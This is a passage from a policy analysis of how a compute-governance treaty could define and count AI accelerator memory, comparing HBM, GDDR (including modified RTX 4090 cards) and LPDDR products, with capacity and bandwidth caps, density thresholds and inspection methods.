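| LPDDR5X package, 64 data lines | 68 GB/s | 99 mm² | 0.69 |
| LPDDR5X package, 32 data lines | 34 GB/s | 186 mm² | 0.18 |

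The threshold of 2 is well below the density of HBM2, which reached the market in 2016 and has a density of about 3.1 by the estimate in The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*. Negotiators could set the threshold anywhere between 1.2 and 3 without changing the status of any product mentioned so far. HBM4 should also be well above it. Its stacks have a larger footprint than HBM3's, according to I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations*, but even a stack with twice the area of Micron's HBM3E would reach about 8 at the standard's 2 TB/s.

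Density is much less reliable for telling one generation of HBM from the next. The US licence exemption for HBM applies below 3.3, and officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that they meant to let HBM2 through under strict conditions (*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). HBM2 is below that limit at 3.1, and Micron's HBM2E is above it at 3.7. However, The Next Platform did not have exact stack areas and assumed 100 to 125 mm². At 125 mm², Micron's HBM2E would come to 3.28 and qualify for the exemption. A cap that weights newer stacks more heavily than older ones should therefore use bandwidth rather than density to set the weights.

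The rule's use of package area also matters more for old stacks than for new ones. To lower an HBM2E stack's bandwidth density to 2 GB/s per mm², a manufacturer would need a package of 205 mm², less than twice the stack's own footprint. An HBM3E stack would need a package of at least 600 mm², about five times its footprint, and a processor has limited edge space for such packages. A treaty could keep larger packages from lowering the figure by always using the area of the stack itself.

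The line will also need revising as graphics memory gets faster. Micron's previous generation, GDDR6, delivers 72 GB/s from a package of the same size, a density of 0.43. GDDR7's density ranges from about 1.5 times that to over 2.5 times. One more generation with a similar gain could pass 2, and gaming cards would then count as HBM. Raising the threshold to 4 would prevent this, but it would also exclude HBM2E and the many older accelerators that use it. It would help to also require that the memory consist of layers joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Some large server modules also contain such layers, but their density is far too low to count.

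### Huawei's stacks, bonded DRAM and stacked flash

Three products or designs test these definitions harder than GDDR7 does.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own stacked memory in its Ascend 950 chips. The cheaper version, HiBL 1.0, would provide 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s per chip, for a chip that mainly processes prompts. The faster version, HiZQ 2.0, would provide 144 GB and 4 TB/s for the 950DT, a chip for generating text and for training. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT might make most of this memory, or Huawei might make it with partners. By November 2026 the 950DT was Huawei's best processor and cost about $37,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei was so short of HBM that it had told customers to find the memory for their servers themselves.

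Huawei calls this memory HBM, so a definition by name would probably cover it unless Huawei renamed it. A definition by standard might not, because a company that makes memory for its own processors doesn't need to follow JEDEC standards. The result of the density test depends on how many stacks share the bandwidth. If each stack has the same footprint as Micron's HBM3E, the faster memory would reach about 4 even if Huawei spread it over eight stacks. The cheaper memory would reach 3.3 with four stacks but only 1.7 with eight, which is below the threshold of 2. A chip with 128 GB of stacked memory could therefore go uncounted because its stacks are slow. Meeting the condition about layers and vertical connections would not change this if memory also had to pass the density test, so negotiators who wanted to cover slow stacks would need a lower threshold for them.

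The second hard case is DRAM bonded directly on top of a logic chip. In an ordinary accelerator, the HBM is beside the processor and the wires run between their edges. Bonding puts the two face to face, so connections can cover the whole surface. Alibaba researchers presented such a chip for recommendation systems in 2022, and Ma and Patterson list stacking memory on logic as one of their research directions. The leading accelerators of late 2026 still have their HBM beside the processor. Heat is one obstacle, since the processor warms the memory above it and DRAM loses data faster when it is hot.

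Bonded DRAM would easily exceed the threshold in a bandwidth-density test. A layer of 600 mm², about the size of a large processor, would exceed it at any bandwidth above 1.2 TB/s. Inspectors could apply the test only to the finished chip, because before bonding the DRAM is a bare layer of silicon with no fast connection to measure. After bonding, the US rule excludes the DRAM because the package's main function is processing. Definitions based on the term "HBM" or the JEDEC standard would also miss it. A treaty would have to count any DRAM in the finished chip whose connection to the logic exceeds the density limit, even if that DRAM was never sold as a separate part.

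The same problem could arise in a milder form with HBM itself. Every stack has a base layer of logic that connects it to the processor, and Micron notes that this layer adds other functions too. The US rule covers a stack on a control chip but excludes a package that mainly processes data. If memory makers move more of the arithmetic into the base layer, regulators will have to decide when a stack counts as a processor. A cap could avoid this question by counting the HBM either way.

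High-bandwidth flash is the third case. Flash, the memory used in solid-state drives and phone storage, keeps its data without power. In 2025 the flash maker SanDisk proposed stacking it much as HBM makers stack DRAM and placing the stacks beside a processor. Its first-generation design has about 512 GB per stack and can read 1.6 TB/s. One stack would hold as much as ten or eleven of the 48 GB HBM4 stacks in Ma and Patterson's comparison, and its reading speed would be about the same as that of a single HBM4 stack. SanDisk planned to ship samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI devices with this memory in early 2027, so it has probably not yet reached data centres in significant quantities.

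Flash is slow to write and wears out after many writes. It could hold a model's weights, which stay the same for weeks, but not the KV cache, which changes with every token. An accelerator with both types of memory could put the weights in flash and keep its HBM for caches. If the cap counted only HBM, the accelerator's owner could serve many more users without using more of the allowance.

This flash would count on bandwidth and area alone. A stack reading 1.6 TB/s would have to cover 800 mm², several times the footprint of HBM, for its density to fall to 2 GB/s per mm². But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its entry for HBM and clarified that this includes DRAM outside the JEDEC standard. Flash is not DRAM, so an exporter would have a good argument that the entry does not cover it. A treaty could avoid this dispute by applying its density test to memory of any type, but it would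 then have to decide whether a gigabyte of flash should use up as much allowance as a gigabyte of HBM. Under a capacity cap, one flash stack might use up too much allowance to be worth having, while under a bandwidth cap it would use up about as much as one stack of HBM4.

### HBM that is already inside a chip

Even a perfect definition of HBM would fail if it applied only to loose stacks. The US entry excludes HBM packaged with a processor, so it would count none of the 107 TB in the 758 H200s that fit under the US data-centre threshold. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, citing The Information, that smugglers had used this exclusion to bring restricted memory into China.

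An inspector can count packaged HBM by identifying the chip model, looking up its memory and multiplying by the number of chips. Reconciling this figure with the number of stacks that left the memory factories is harder, because some stacks never end up in a working chip. Micron explains that a manufacturer cannot replace a faulty stack on a silicon interposer, the layer that carries the wiring between memory and processor. Without built-in repair, one bad joint can ruin the whole package, including the processor and several good stacks.

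These losses could be large. AI Frontiers assumes that in Chinese production, seven in ten packaged AI chips work. At that rate, only about 700 of every 1,000 stacks sent to a packaging plant would reach a data centre in usable chips. A treaty that borrowed the 1% tolerance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's licence exemption would need a record of each rejected package. Inspectors would also have to keep the rejects or watch the plant destroy them, because otherwise a party could report good chips as scrap.

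Stacks that haven't yet been installed in accelerators also need to be counted, because a party can keep them for later. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks while the US government was preparing its HBM controls, and Chinese companies reportedly acquired another 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. If all 13 million held 16 GB, the larger of the two sizes Micron lists for HBM2E, they would contain about 208,000 TB, nearly as much memory as 1.5 million H200s. A cap that covered only new production would miss this stockpile, and a cap that covered only installed accelerators would miss it until Huawei had built the chips. The parties would have to declare their loose stacks at the start, and those declarations would be much harder to check than the output of a factory under inspection.

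### Would designers switch to memory that does not count?

The main objection to counting only HBM is that designers would make accelerators with graphics or low-power memory, and buyers would switch to them. A cap that covered nearly all leading accelerators when it was signed might cover far fewer a few chip generations later. The Next Platform points out that China built supercomputers in 2021 that appear to use DDR4, an older kind of server memory, with processors from a dated manufacturing process. Designers who cannot get HBM, or who avoid it to stay under the cap, can still build very large machines.

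Defenders of the HBM-only count reply that these substitutes are slower, and that large AI companies are paying for speed. The substitutes are slower partly because a circuit board can carry fewer data lines. Micron puts the practical limit at about 384 per processor, whereas one HBM2E stack has 1,024. To compensate, a board designer has to send data faster down each line, which takes more power. In Micron's comparison, a processor with six HBM2E stacks gets about 2,450 GB/s, while one with twelve packages of GDDR6 gets 768 GB/s. Newer graphics memory is faster than the first generations of HBM but slower than the current one. At the top of Wccftech's range, twelve GDDR7 packages would deliver 2,304 GB/s, less than half the bandwidth of an H200 and about an eighth of a Rubin's.

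The price of HBM supports the reply. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an NVIDIA AI chip. Designers therefore already had a strong reason to replace it with something cheaper, but they have not done so in their leading chips. This is because, according to CSIS, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs cannot afford to have them idle 90% of the time waiting for slow memory. In China, where US rules have restricted HBM for almost two years, buyers have been willing to pay far more for it. According to Tom's Hardware, a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack sold for about $4,000, compared with several hundred dollars a year earlier.

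A cap would create different incentives from a ban, though. The ban leaves Chinese buyers short of HBM even for the work that needs it most. A party under a cap could reserve its HBM allowance for generating text and move work that needs much less bandwidth, such as processing prompts and much of training, to chips with other memory. Huawei already plans to use slower, cheaper memory in its chip for processing prompts. The loss of speed would therefore fall mainly on work that can tolerate it, and the party's total AI capacity would shrink less than one would expect from the bandwidth figures.

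The reply also compares one chip with another, but a party can buy more chips. A thousand RTX PRO 6000 cards have 96 TB of graphics memory with a combined bandwidth of 1,792 TB/s, and an HBM-only count would include none of it. They match about 370 H200s in bandwidth and about 680 in capacity. The loss of speed is therefore a better argument for counting only HBM under a bandwidth cap than under a capacity cap. That argument is strongest for a very large model that has to answer quickly, because the operator must split the model over many cards and wait while they exchange results. If the model fits on one card, the operator can run a separate copy on each.

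## Should graphics memory count, including on modified cards?

The closest thing to a natural experiment on graphics memory began in April 2025, when the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips with more than about 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. This halted sales of NVIDIA's H20, an HBM chip made for the Chinese market with 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth. NVIDIA responded by preparing a graphics card, the RTX 6000D. That May, *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* (Mo and Potkin, 2025) reported that the card would use ordinary GDDR7 and would not need the advanced packaging that joins HBM to a processor. Its sources expected the card to cost $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20.

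NVIDIA had published no formal specifications when the card went on sale that September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU, which is now banned*, and reports of its bandwidth conflict. CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) gives 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 1,570 GB/s, which would be well over it. Club386 describes a video of a reviewer taking the card apart. The card has 84 GB of memory in 28 chips, four fewer than the RTX PRO 6000, and 448 data lines instead of 512. Club386 attributes the lower bandwidth to the missing lines but reports no bandwidth measurement.

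Dividing each bandwidth by the number of data lines suggests where the two figures come from.

| Card | Capacity | Data lines | Bandwidth | Speed of each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | 96 GB | 512 | 1,792 GB/s | 28 gigabits/s |
| RTX PRO 6000, server edition | 96 GB | 512 | 1,597 GB/s | 25 gigabits/s |
| RTX 6000D, according to Club386 | 84 GB | 448 | 1,570 GB/s | 28 gigabits/s |
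| RTX 6000D, according to CP24 | 84 GB | 448 | 1,398 GB/s | 25 gigabits/s |

The lower figure is probably right. The higher one assumes that the RTX 6000D's memory runs as fast as the workstation card's, but Club386 itself identifies the RTX 6000D as a variant of the server edition, whose memory is slower. If the lower figure is right, NVIDIA could have met the limit just by removing an eighth of the server card's data lines and the memory attached to them.

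Even after NVIDIA's cuts, the RTX 6000D has more memory than an H100, which has 80 GB. A limit on bandwidth alone does little to restrict capacity, because a designer can add gigabytes without adding data lines. A cap that counted only HBM would not have required NVIDIA to cut anything.

### Why the RTX 6000D sold poorly

JPMorgan forecast that 1.5 million cards would be produced in the second half of 2025, according to CP24, and Morgan Stanley said 2 million were in the pipeline. The 1.5 million cards in JPMorgan's forecast would have held 126,000 TB of graphics memory, about as much memory as 890,000 H200s. But demand was lukewarm. Two people with knowledge of the purchasing discussions told Reuters, in a report carried by CP24, that some major Chinese technology companies had decided not to order any.

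Price was one reason. The RTX 6000D cost about $7,000, but in tests of samples it was slower than NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 5090. US rules ban sales of the RTX 5090 to China, but grey-market sellers offered it for less than half the price of the RTX 6000D. The largest buyers were also waiting for HBM chips. The United States had allowed H20 sales again in July, although shipments had not restarted, and buyers hoped Washington would approve the B30A, a much faster chip.

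A day after the Reuters report, Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators had banned China's biggest technology companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips, including this one. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D* names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies affected. Tom's Hardware suggests that the ban may be the real reason for the weak demand. The companies may well have expected the ban, because the authorities had already summoned some of them to explain their H20 purchases.

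The RTX 6000D's poor sales are weak evidence that AI companies can't use graphics memory, because the RTX 5090, which undercut it, also uses GDDR7. Buyers' interest in the H20 and B30A suggests that large companies prefer HBM when they can get it. But under an HBM-only cap, choosing HBM would also use up allowance, a constraint that Chinese buyers in 2025 did not face.

### Running and training models on graphics cards

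The RTX 6000D can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight and still has 14 GB free, enough for the KV caches of about ten conversations of 4,000 tokens. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, so the same model needs at least three of them, which must exchange results for every token.

These exchanges are slow because the cards lack NVLink, the fast connection that NVIDIA builds into its data-centre chips. *Puro-2B* (2026), a project that trained a small language model on RTX 5090s, reports that the link between two of these cards in one machine carries 128 GB/s. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) gives 3.6 TB/s for a Rubin GPU's NVLink connection, about 28 times as much.

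*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested models small enough for one gaming card. Splitting a model over two cards made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast, with the smallest gain for a larger model, Gemma3-12B. The link between the cards is a more likely cause of that small gain than the paper's explanation, memory bandwidth, since a second card doubles the total bandwidth. The main benefit of the second card was room for longer texts, which raised the limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 or more. Adding up rated bandwidth would therefore overstate how fast a group of gaming cards can run a model for one user, while adding up capacity gives a fairly accurate measure of how much they can hold.

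A single card can be quite useful. Running an 8-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token prompt, the RTX 5090 began answering after 0.45 seconds, while the much cheaper RTX 5060 Ti took 9.7 seconds.

Researchers also train on these cards. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, which has 24 GB of memory. One card was enough for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and two were enough for 8 billion. The researchers saved memory by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

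*BlenderFORGE* (2026) used eight RTX 5090s to train a model to edit 3D scenes. The first stage of training took eight hours, and a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, took ten days. During the second stage, up to eight more cards rendered the scenes the model had edited. An inspector who saw those cards producing images could easily have mistaken this part of the training for ordinary graphics work. All sixteen cards together have 512 GB of memory, well below the 1,280 GB at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require an owner to declare a cluster.

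The models in these projects are far smaller than those of the leading AI companies, so the projects don't show that anyone could train a frontier model on gaming cards at a sensible cost. Puro-2B was meant to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model released by Alibaba, for less than $5,090. Its calculations explain why researchers with little money choose gaming cards. An RTX 5090, which is a gaming card, rented for $0.31 an hour and an RTX PRO 6000 for $1.89, although both have a memory bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s. The RTX 5090 also provided about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar.

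How much a graphics card counts toward a cap depends on whether the cap measures memory capacity or bandwidth. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a project on training image generators cheaply, compared the RTX 4090 with the A40, an older data-centre card that also uses graphics memory. The A40 has 48 GB, twice as much as the RTX 4090, but its bandwidth is 696 GB/s instead of 1,008 GB/s. Each training step took 0.61 seconds on the A40 and 0.31 on the RTX 4090. The job used only about 15 GB, so the A40's extra capacity didn't help. A capacity cap would still count the A40 as twice the RTX 4090. A bandwidth cap would at least rank the two cards correctly, though part of the RTX 4090's lead comes from its faster arithmetic and larger on-chip cache.

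### NVIDIA's plan for graphics memory in the data centre

In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a data-centre chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM. NVIDIA designed it for prefill (processing prompts), which does not need HBM's bandwidth, as the reference page *Rubin CPX* explains. NVIDIA expected it to be available at the end of 2026.

NVIDIA left the Rubin CPX off the roadmap it presented at its GTC conference in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Ian Buck, the NVIDIA vice president responsible for data-centre computing, confirmed the change in a press session that Tom's Hardware transcribed in *GTC 2026* (2026). "We've pulled CPX," he said, so that the company could concentrate on its Groq 3 chips, which speed up text generation. He said existing GPUs could handle prefill for now, but he still called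 the CPX a good idea and said NVIDIA would think about it more for the next generation.

The plan may have changed again since then. Hardwareluxx reports an unconfirmed prediction by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows NVIDIA's suppliers, that the Rubin CPX will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of HBM4 instead of the GDDR7.

If Kuo is right, an HBM-only count would include all of the chip's memory, but it would have included none of the memory in the original design. Hardwareluxx also reports that NVIDIA recommends one CPX for each Rubin GPU. If NVIDIA had sold the GDDR7 version in that ratio, each pair of chips would have had 416 GB of memory, and an HBM-only count would have missed 31% of it. Another designer could still build a chip like the GDDR7 version, since NVIDIA has not said that graphics memory was unsuitable and Buck's explanation was about the company's priorities.

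### How a graphics card gets twice its memory

HBM is hard to alter once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor. Graphics memory is on the circuit board, so other companies can build cards that pair NVIDIA's processor with more memory than NVIDIA intended. The best-documented example is an RTX 4090 with 48 GB instead of 24 GB.

A GPU reaches its memory through a fixed number of channels, each a group of data lines. The RTX 4090 normally has twelve 2 GB memory chips, one on each channel. The modified card has 24, on both sides of the board, with each pair sharing a channel. Each chip in a pair uses half of the channel's lines, so the card's capacity doubles but its bandwidth, the amount of data it can transfer per second, stays the same. Manufacturers use the same arrangement in their own products, including the RTX 6000D, which has 28 chips on 14 channels.

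The extra memory therefore lets the card hold larger models but does not let it read them any faster. The processor takes about 24 milliseconds to read 24 GB and 48 milliseconds to read 48 GB. A model that fills the modified card will answer more slowly than one that fills the original, but it would not have fitted on the original. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 35 GB and could generate at most 29 tokens a second for one user at the RTX 4090's bandwidth. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* covers a test in which the modified card ran models of this size, and puts the card's bandwidth at about 1 TB/s, the same as an unmodified card's.

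Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a Russian reviewer's tests of a card borrowed from a shop that listed it at about $4,400. The card worked with NVIDIA's standard drivers and kept a fairly steady speed through half an hour of heavy load, though it was extremely loud. Its blower-style cooler suits tightly packed servers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* reports a liquid-cooled version selling for $3,400 in China. Hardware Corner warns that such cards probably contain used processors and come without an official warranty.

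Nobody seems to have published a count of modified graphics cards, but Tom's Hardware describes them as increasingly common in China. According to Overclock3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, Chinese companies use modified cards, including 48 GB versions of the RTX 4090D and 32 GB versions of the RTX 4080 Super, in servers for cloud AI services.

The RTX 4090D is a slower RTX 4090 that NVIDIA made for China because of US limits on processing speed. NVIDIA left its memory unchanged, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. The RTX 5090D has about 29% less AI speed than the RTX 5090 but the same 32 GB of memory. The speed limits therefore did not reduce either card's memory, and modifiers later doubled the RTX 4090D's.

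Reports of still larger conversions are only rumours so far. TweakTown mentions an RTX 4090 with 96 GB, and Tom's Hardware mentions RTX 5090s with 80 GB or 128 GB, but neither describes a test. There is some reason to doubt the RTX 5090 reports, because a 128 GB card would need 4 GB chips and an 80 GB card would need a mixture of sizes. An RTX 5090 has enough data lines for 32 chips in pairs. With 3 GB chips, the size used in the RTX 6000D, it would have 96 GB, like the RTX PRO 6000.

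### Finding the extra memory

Looking up each model's memory works for HBM accelerators, but for graphics cards it can give half the true amount. Suppose an owner has 53 RTX 4090s modified to hold 48 GB each. A list of models would give 24 GB for each card, or 1,272 GB in total, which is just under the draft treaty's threshold of 1,280 GB, while the cards hold 2,544 GB.

The modification adds memory but leaves bandwidth at about 53 TB/s, so inspectors would need to find the extra memory only if the cap limits capacity.

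Model lists have other gaps. NVIDIA itself sells the RTX PRO 5000 with either 48 GB or 72 GB of memory, so a list that gave one figure for that model would be wrong for some cards. Chinese sellers also build desktop cards, such as the "RTX 4080M", from laptop processors (Tom's Hardware, *Reviewer tests RTX 4080M desktop graphics card powered by salvaged laptop silicon*). These cards have no official drivers, and a list based on manufacturers' catalogues would omit them.

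An inspector who opened a modified RTX 4090 would find 24 memory chips instead of the standard 12. Counting chips is not always enough, because NVIDIA could make a 72 GB card from a 48 GB one by replacing the 2 GB chips with the same number of 3 GB chips, so the inspector needs to read the part numbers too. Inspectors could also measure capacity without opening the card, by filling the memory with test data and reading it back. They could do this on a random sample, much as the January 2026 export rule lets laboratories test a sample from each batch.

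Records from the memory factories could also help, because those factories make the extra chips used on modified cards. But they are less informative than HBM records, because graphics memory goes to many more buyers and modifiers may be able to reuse chips from old cards.

### Gaming cards and the exemption for them

The main argument against counting graphics memory is that most graphics cards are for games. NVIDIA's gaming division earned $2.54 billion in one quarter, according to HotHardware, compared with $35.58 billion for its data-centre division. If NVIDIA received $500 per gaming GPU, an illustrative assumption, it sold about five million that quarter. Most of these end up in homes, which inspectors could not visit, and few governments would ask citizens to declare their gaming computers under an arms-control treaty.

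Most proposals therefore leave gaming cards out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that plans for AI governance and verification generally do not cover consumer hardware. The GAIN AI Act, a US bill that Congress dropped from the annual defence act, would have exempted products "not designed or marketed for data centers", according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*.

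This wording would exempt nearly all household cards, but sellers decide how to market a card, and buyers can use it for other purposes. NVIDIA designed the RTX 5090 for gamers, yet the telemetry study lists the ones it tested as cloud hardware, alongside H100s and H200s. A modified RTX 4090 in a Chinese cloud server also began as a gaming card, and the wording leaves unclear whether the exemption would depend on the card's original design or its altered form.

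Professional cards are even harder to classify. The exemption could cover the workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 but not the server edition, even though the server edition has slower memory. NVIDIA advertises the 72 GB RTX PRO 5000 for desktop AI and recommends it to teams that would rather run models on their own workstations than depend on a data centre. A company could fill a building with these cards and cite NVIDIA's advertising to argue that none of them should count.

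An exemption could instead depend on the memory in each card. A limit of 24 GB would exempt ordinary RTX 4090s but count RTX 5090s and modified cards, if inspectors went by the memory actually installed. The operator of a large AI service could still buy thousands of exempt cards, though the slow links between them would make large models awkward to run. Memory bandwidth would be a poor basis for this exemption, because the RTX 5090 has the same 1.8 TB/s as the RTX PRO 6000.

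A better exemption would depend on how much graphics memory an owner has in one place or on one network. The draft treaty's threshold of 1,280 GB would exempt any household with one or two cards, but it would cover 41 RTX 5090s, 54 ordinary RTX 4090s or 27 modified ones. Nobody would need to decide what a card was designed for. The threshold would also cover some owners who do no AI work, such as film studios with rooms full of rendering machines, or a gaming café with 81 RTX 5080s at 16 GB each. The café's owner would have to make a declaration and might be inspected, but this would be a much smaller nuisance than registering every gaming card in the country.

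## Should low-power memory count?

Low-power memory (LPDDR) is even more widespread than graphics memory, because nearly every phone and most thin laptops contain some. It has also moved into data centres. Two American chip companies have designed accelerators with more LPDDR on one card than NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has HBM. An HBM-only cap would miss the LPDDR on these cards, but extending the cap to all LPDDR would also cover a large share of the world's phones.

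### Accelerators that use phone memory

Memory makers developed LPDDR to extend phone battery life. It runs at a lower voltage than graphics memory or ordinary server memory, so it uses less energy to move each bit. It also costs less per gigabyte than HBM. Qualcomm (2025) chose LPDDR for its AI200 data-centre accelerator, citing high capacity and low cost.

Intel also chose LPDDR over HBM for its GPU D-Series, developed under the name Crescent Island, partly because HBM is in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026), using LPDDR means Intel doesn't have to compete for HBM or the advanced packaging that HBM needs. Techzine's *Intel expands AI portfolio with Crescent Island GPU* notes that peak bandwidth may be lower as a result.

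A designer can recover some of that bandwidth by using more data lines. Hardwareluxx's *Intel GPU D-Series* (2026) reports that Intel's chip has 1,280 lines, each carrying 9.6 gigabits per second, for a total of 1.536 TB/s. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 graphics card reaches 1.8 TB/s with 512 lines, because each line of its GDDR7 is about three times as fast. Intel's chip has about 14% less bandwidth, but it can have five times the memory.

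That 480 GB maximum is for cards from other manufacturers. Intel's own card has 160 GB, according to *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), a presentation by two Intel engineers. *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Intel was supplying samples to customers in October 2026, and TechSpot (2026) puts the official launch in 2027.

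The AI200 is slightly further along. Selected customers have been able to try it through the cloud company Cirrascale since 17 November 2026, according to WebWire's *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*. Each card has 768 GB of memory, and Qualcomm's *AI200* page lists a rack of 56 cards with 43 TB of memory and 414 TB/s of bandwidth. That is twice the HBM capacity of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack but only a quarter to a third of its HBM bandwidth.

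Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo is older, smaller and much cheaper. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* lists 48 or 96 GB of LPDDR4X, an earlier generation of low-power memory, and 408 GB/s of bandwidth. Sellers on Alibaba offered the 96 GB version for less than $1,500 in August 2025, according to Hardware Corner's *Huawei’s Atlas 300I Duo offers 96GB VRAM for local LLMs under $1500* (2025).

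### How many H200s is one card?

The table converts each product into H200s (141 GB and 4.8 TB/s each) and includes Apple's Mac Studio for comparison.

| Product | LPDDR capacity | Bandwidth | H200s by capacity | H200s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Intel GPU D-Series, largest version | 480 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 3.6 | 0.25 |
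| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 96 GB | 0.4 TB/s | 0.7 | 0.09 |

One of Intel's largest cards would use as much of a buyer's allowance as three or four H200s under a capacity cap, but less than a third as much as one H200 under a bandwidth cap. The two measures differ by at least a factor of eight for every product except the AI200, so the choice between capacity and bandwidth matters more for LPDDR than for HBM or graphics memory.

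The AI200's bandwidth of 7.4 TB/s is somewhat uncertain. It is Qualcomm's figure for the rack divided by 56. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Dragonfly* supports it indirectly by giving the card's successor 133 TB/s, 18 times as much, but those numbers probably come from Qualcomm too. To reach 7.4 TB/s with data lines as fast as Intel's, one card would need about 6,200 of them, nearly five times as many as Intel's chip has. A large card with several processors could have that many, but it is a lot of wiring for a circuit board, and a treaty body would want a laboratory to measure the bandwidth.

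Qualcomm gives two figures for the rack's memory capacity, 43 TB on one page and 38.6 TB on another. The lower figure may leave out memory that the cards reserve for purposes such as error correction. A cap would have to specify whether it counts installed or usable memory, since the difference here is 10%, or the memory of about 31 H200s per rack.

Export limits on bandwidth have little effect on this kind of capacity. Qualcomm plans versions of its accelerators for China that stay within US thresholds (James, 2026, *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*). It would need to cut the AI200's bandwidth by about an eighth to get below the 6,500 GB/s limit in the January 2026 rule, but it could keep all 768 GB of memory.

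It is too early to say whether LPDDR will take much of the market from HBM. The Intel and Qualcomm products have barely reached customers, and Huawei's newer inference card, the Atlas 350, instead uses up to 112 GB of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Qualcomm plans to replace ordinary LPDDR in the AI200's successor with memory bonded to the processor, and expects to supply samples in mid-2027. But none of these companies was planning for a cap that exempted LPDDR.

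### Desktops with one memory for everything

In an ordinary desktop computer, the graphics card has its own memory and can reach the rest of the computer's memory only through a slow link. In Apple's Mac Studio, NVIDIA's DGX Spark and computers with AMD's Strix Halo processor, the CPU and GPU share a single pool of LPDDR, so the GPU can use most of the machine's memory to hold a model. The DGX Spark and the Strix Halo machines have up to 128 GB, and the Mac Studio has up to 512 GB.

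A machine with 512 GB can hold some very large models. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each. It would need five H100s or three H200s but fits on one Mac Studio. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters, or 18.5 GB, for each token, so the M5 Ultra's bandwidth allows up to 65 tokens a second for one user. The real speed would be lower, perhaps much lower, but still useful.

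Apple has not always been able to supply this much memory. In March 2026 it withdrew the 512 GB version of the previous Mac Studio during a worldwide memory shortage, which Tom's Hardware's *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option* (2026) attributes to manufacturers moving production to HBM. The M5 Ultra version with 512 GB went on sale in late October, and TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives its starting price as $22,299. The memory upgrade accounts for $15,500 of that, compared with $4,000 on the previous model. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines now cost less than one 512 GB machine.

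### A cluster on a desk

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of "accelerator memory". If that term includes memory shared with a CPU, owners would have to declare a cluster of just eleven 128 GB desktops, which has 1,408 GB. They would also have to declare a cluster of three 512 GB Mac Studios, which have 1,536 GB and together cost about $67,000.

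None of these clusters comes near the draft's other limit, the processing speed of 16 H100s. NVIDIA advertises the DGX Spark at a thousand trillion 4-bit operations per second. Taken at face value, that is a TPP of 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's, so eleven Sparks are slower than three H100s. To reach the limit, each of the three Mac Studios would have to be faster than five H100s, and Apple's chip is far slower than that.

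Accelerator cards give similar results. Three of Intel's largest cards together have 1,440 GB of memory. Each performs 1.3 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the three are about as fast as two H100s. Fourteen Atlas 300I Duos together have 1,344 GB and are also about as fast as two H100s, based on the 280 trillion operations per second per card given in Huawei's user guide. At the 2025 price, the fourteen cards would cost less than $21,000.

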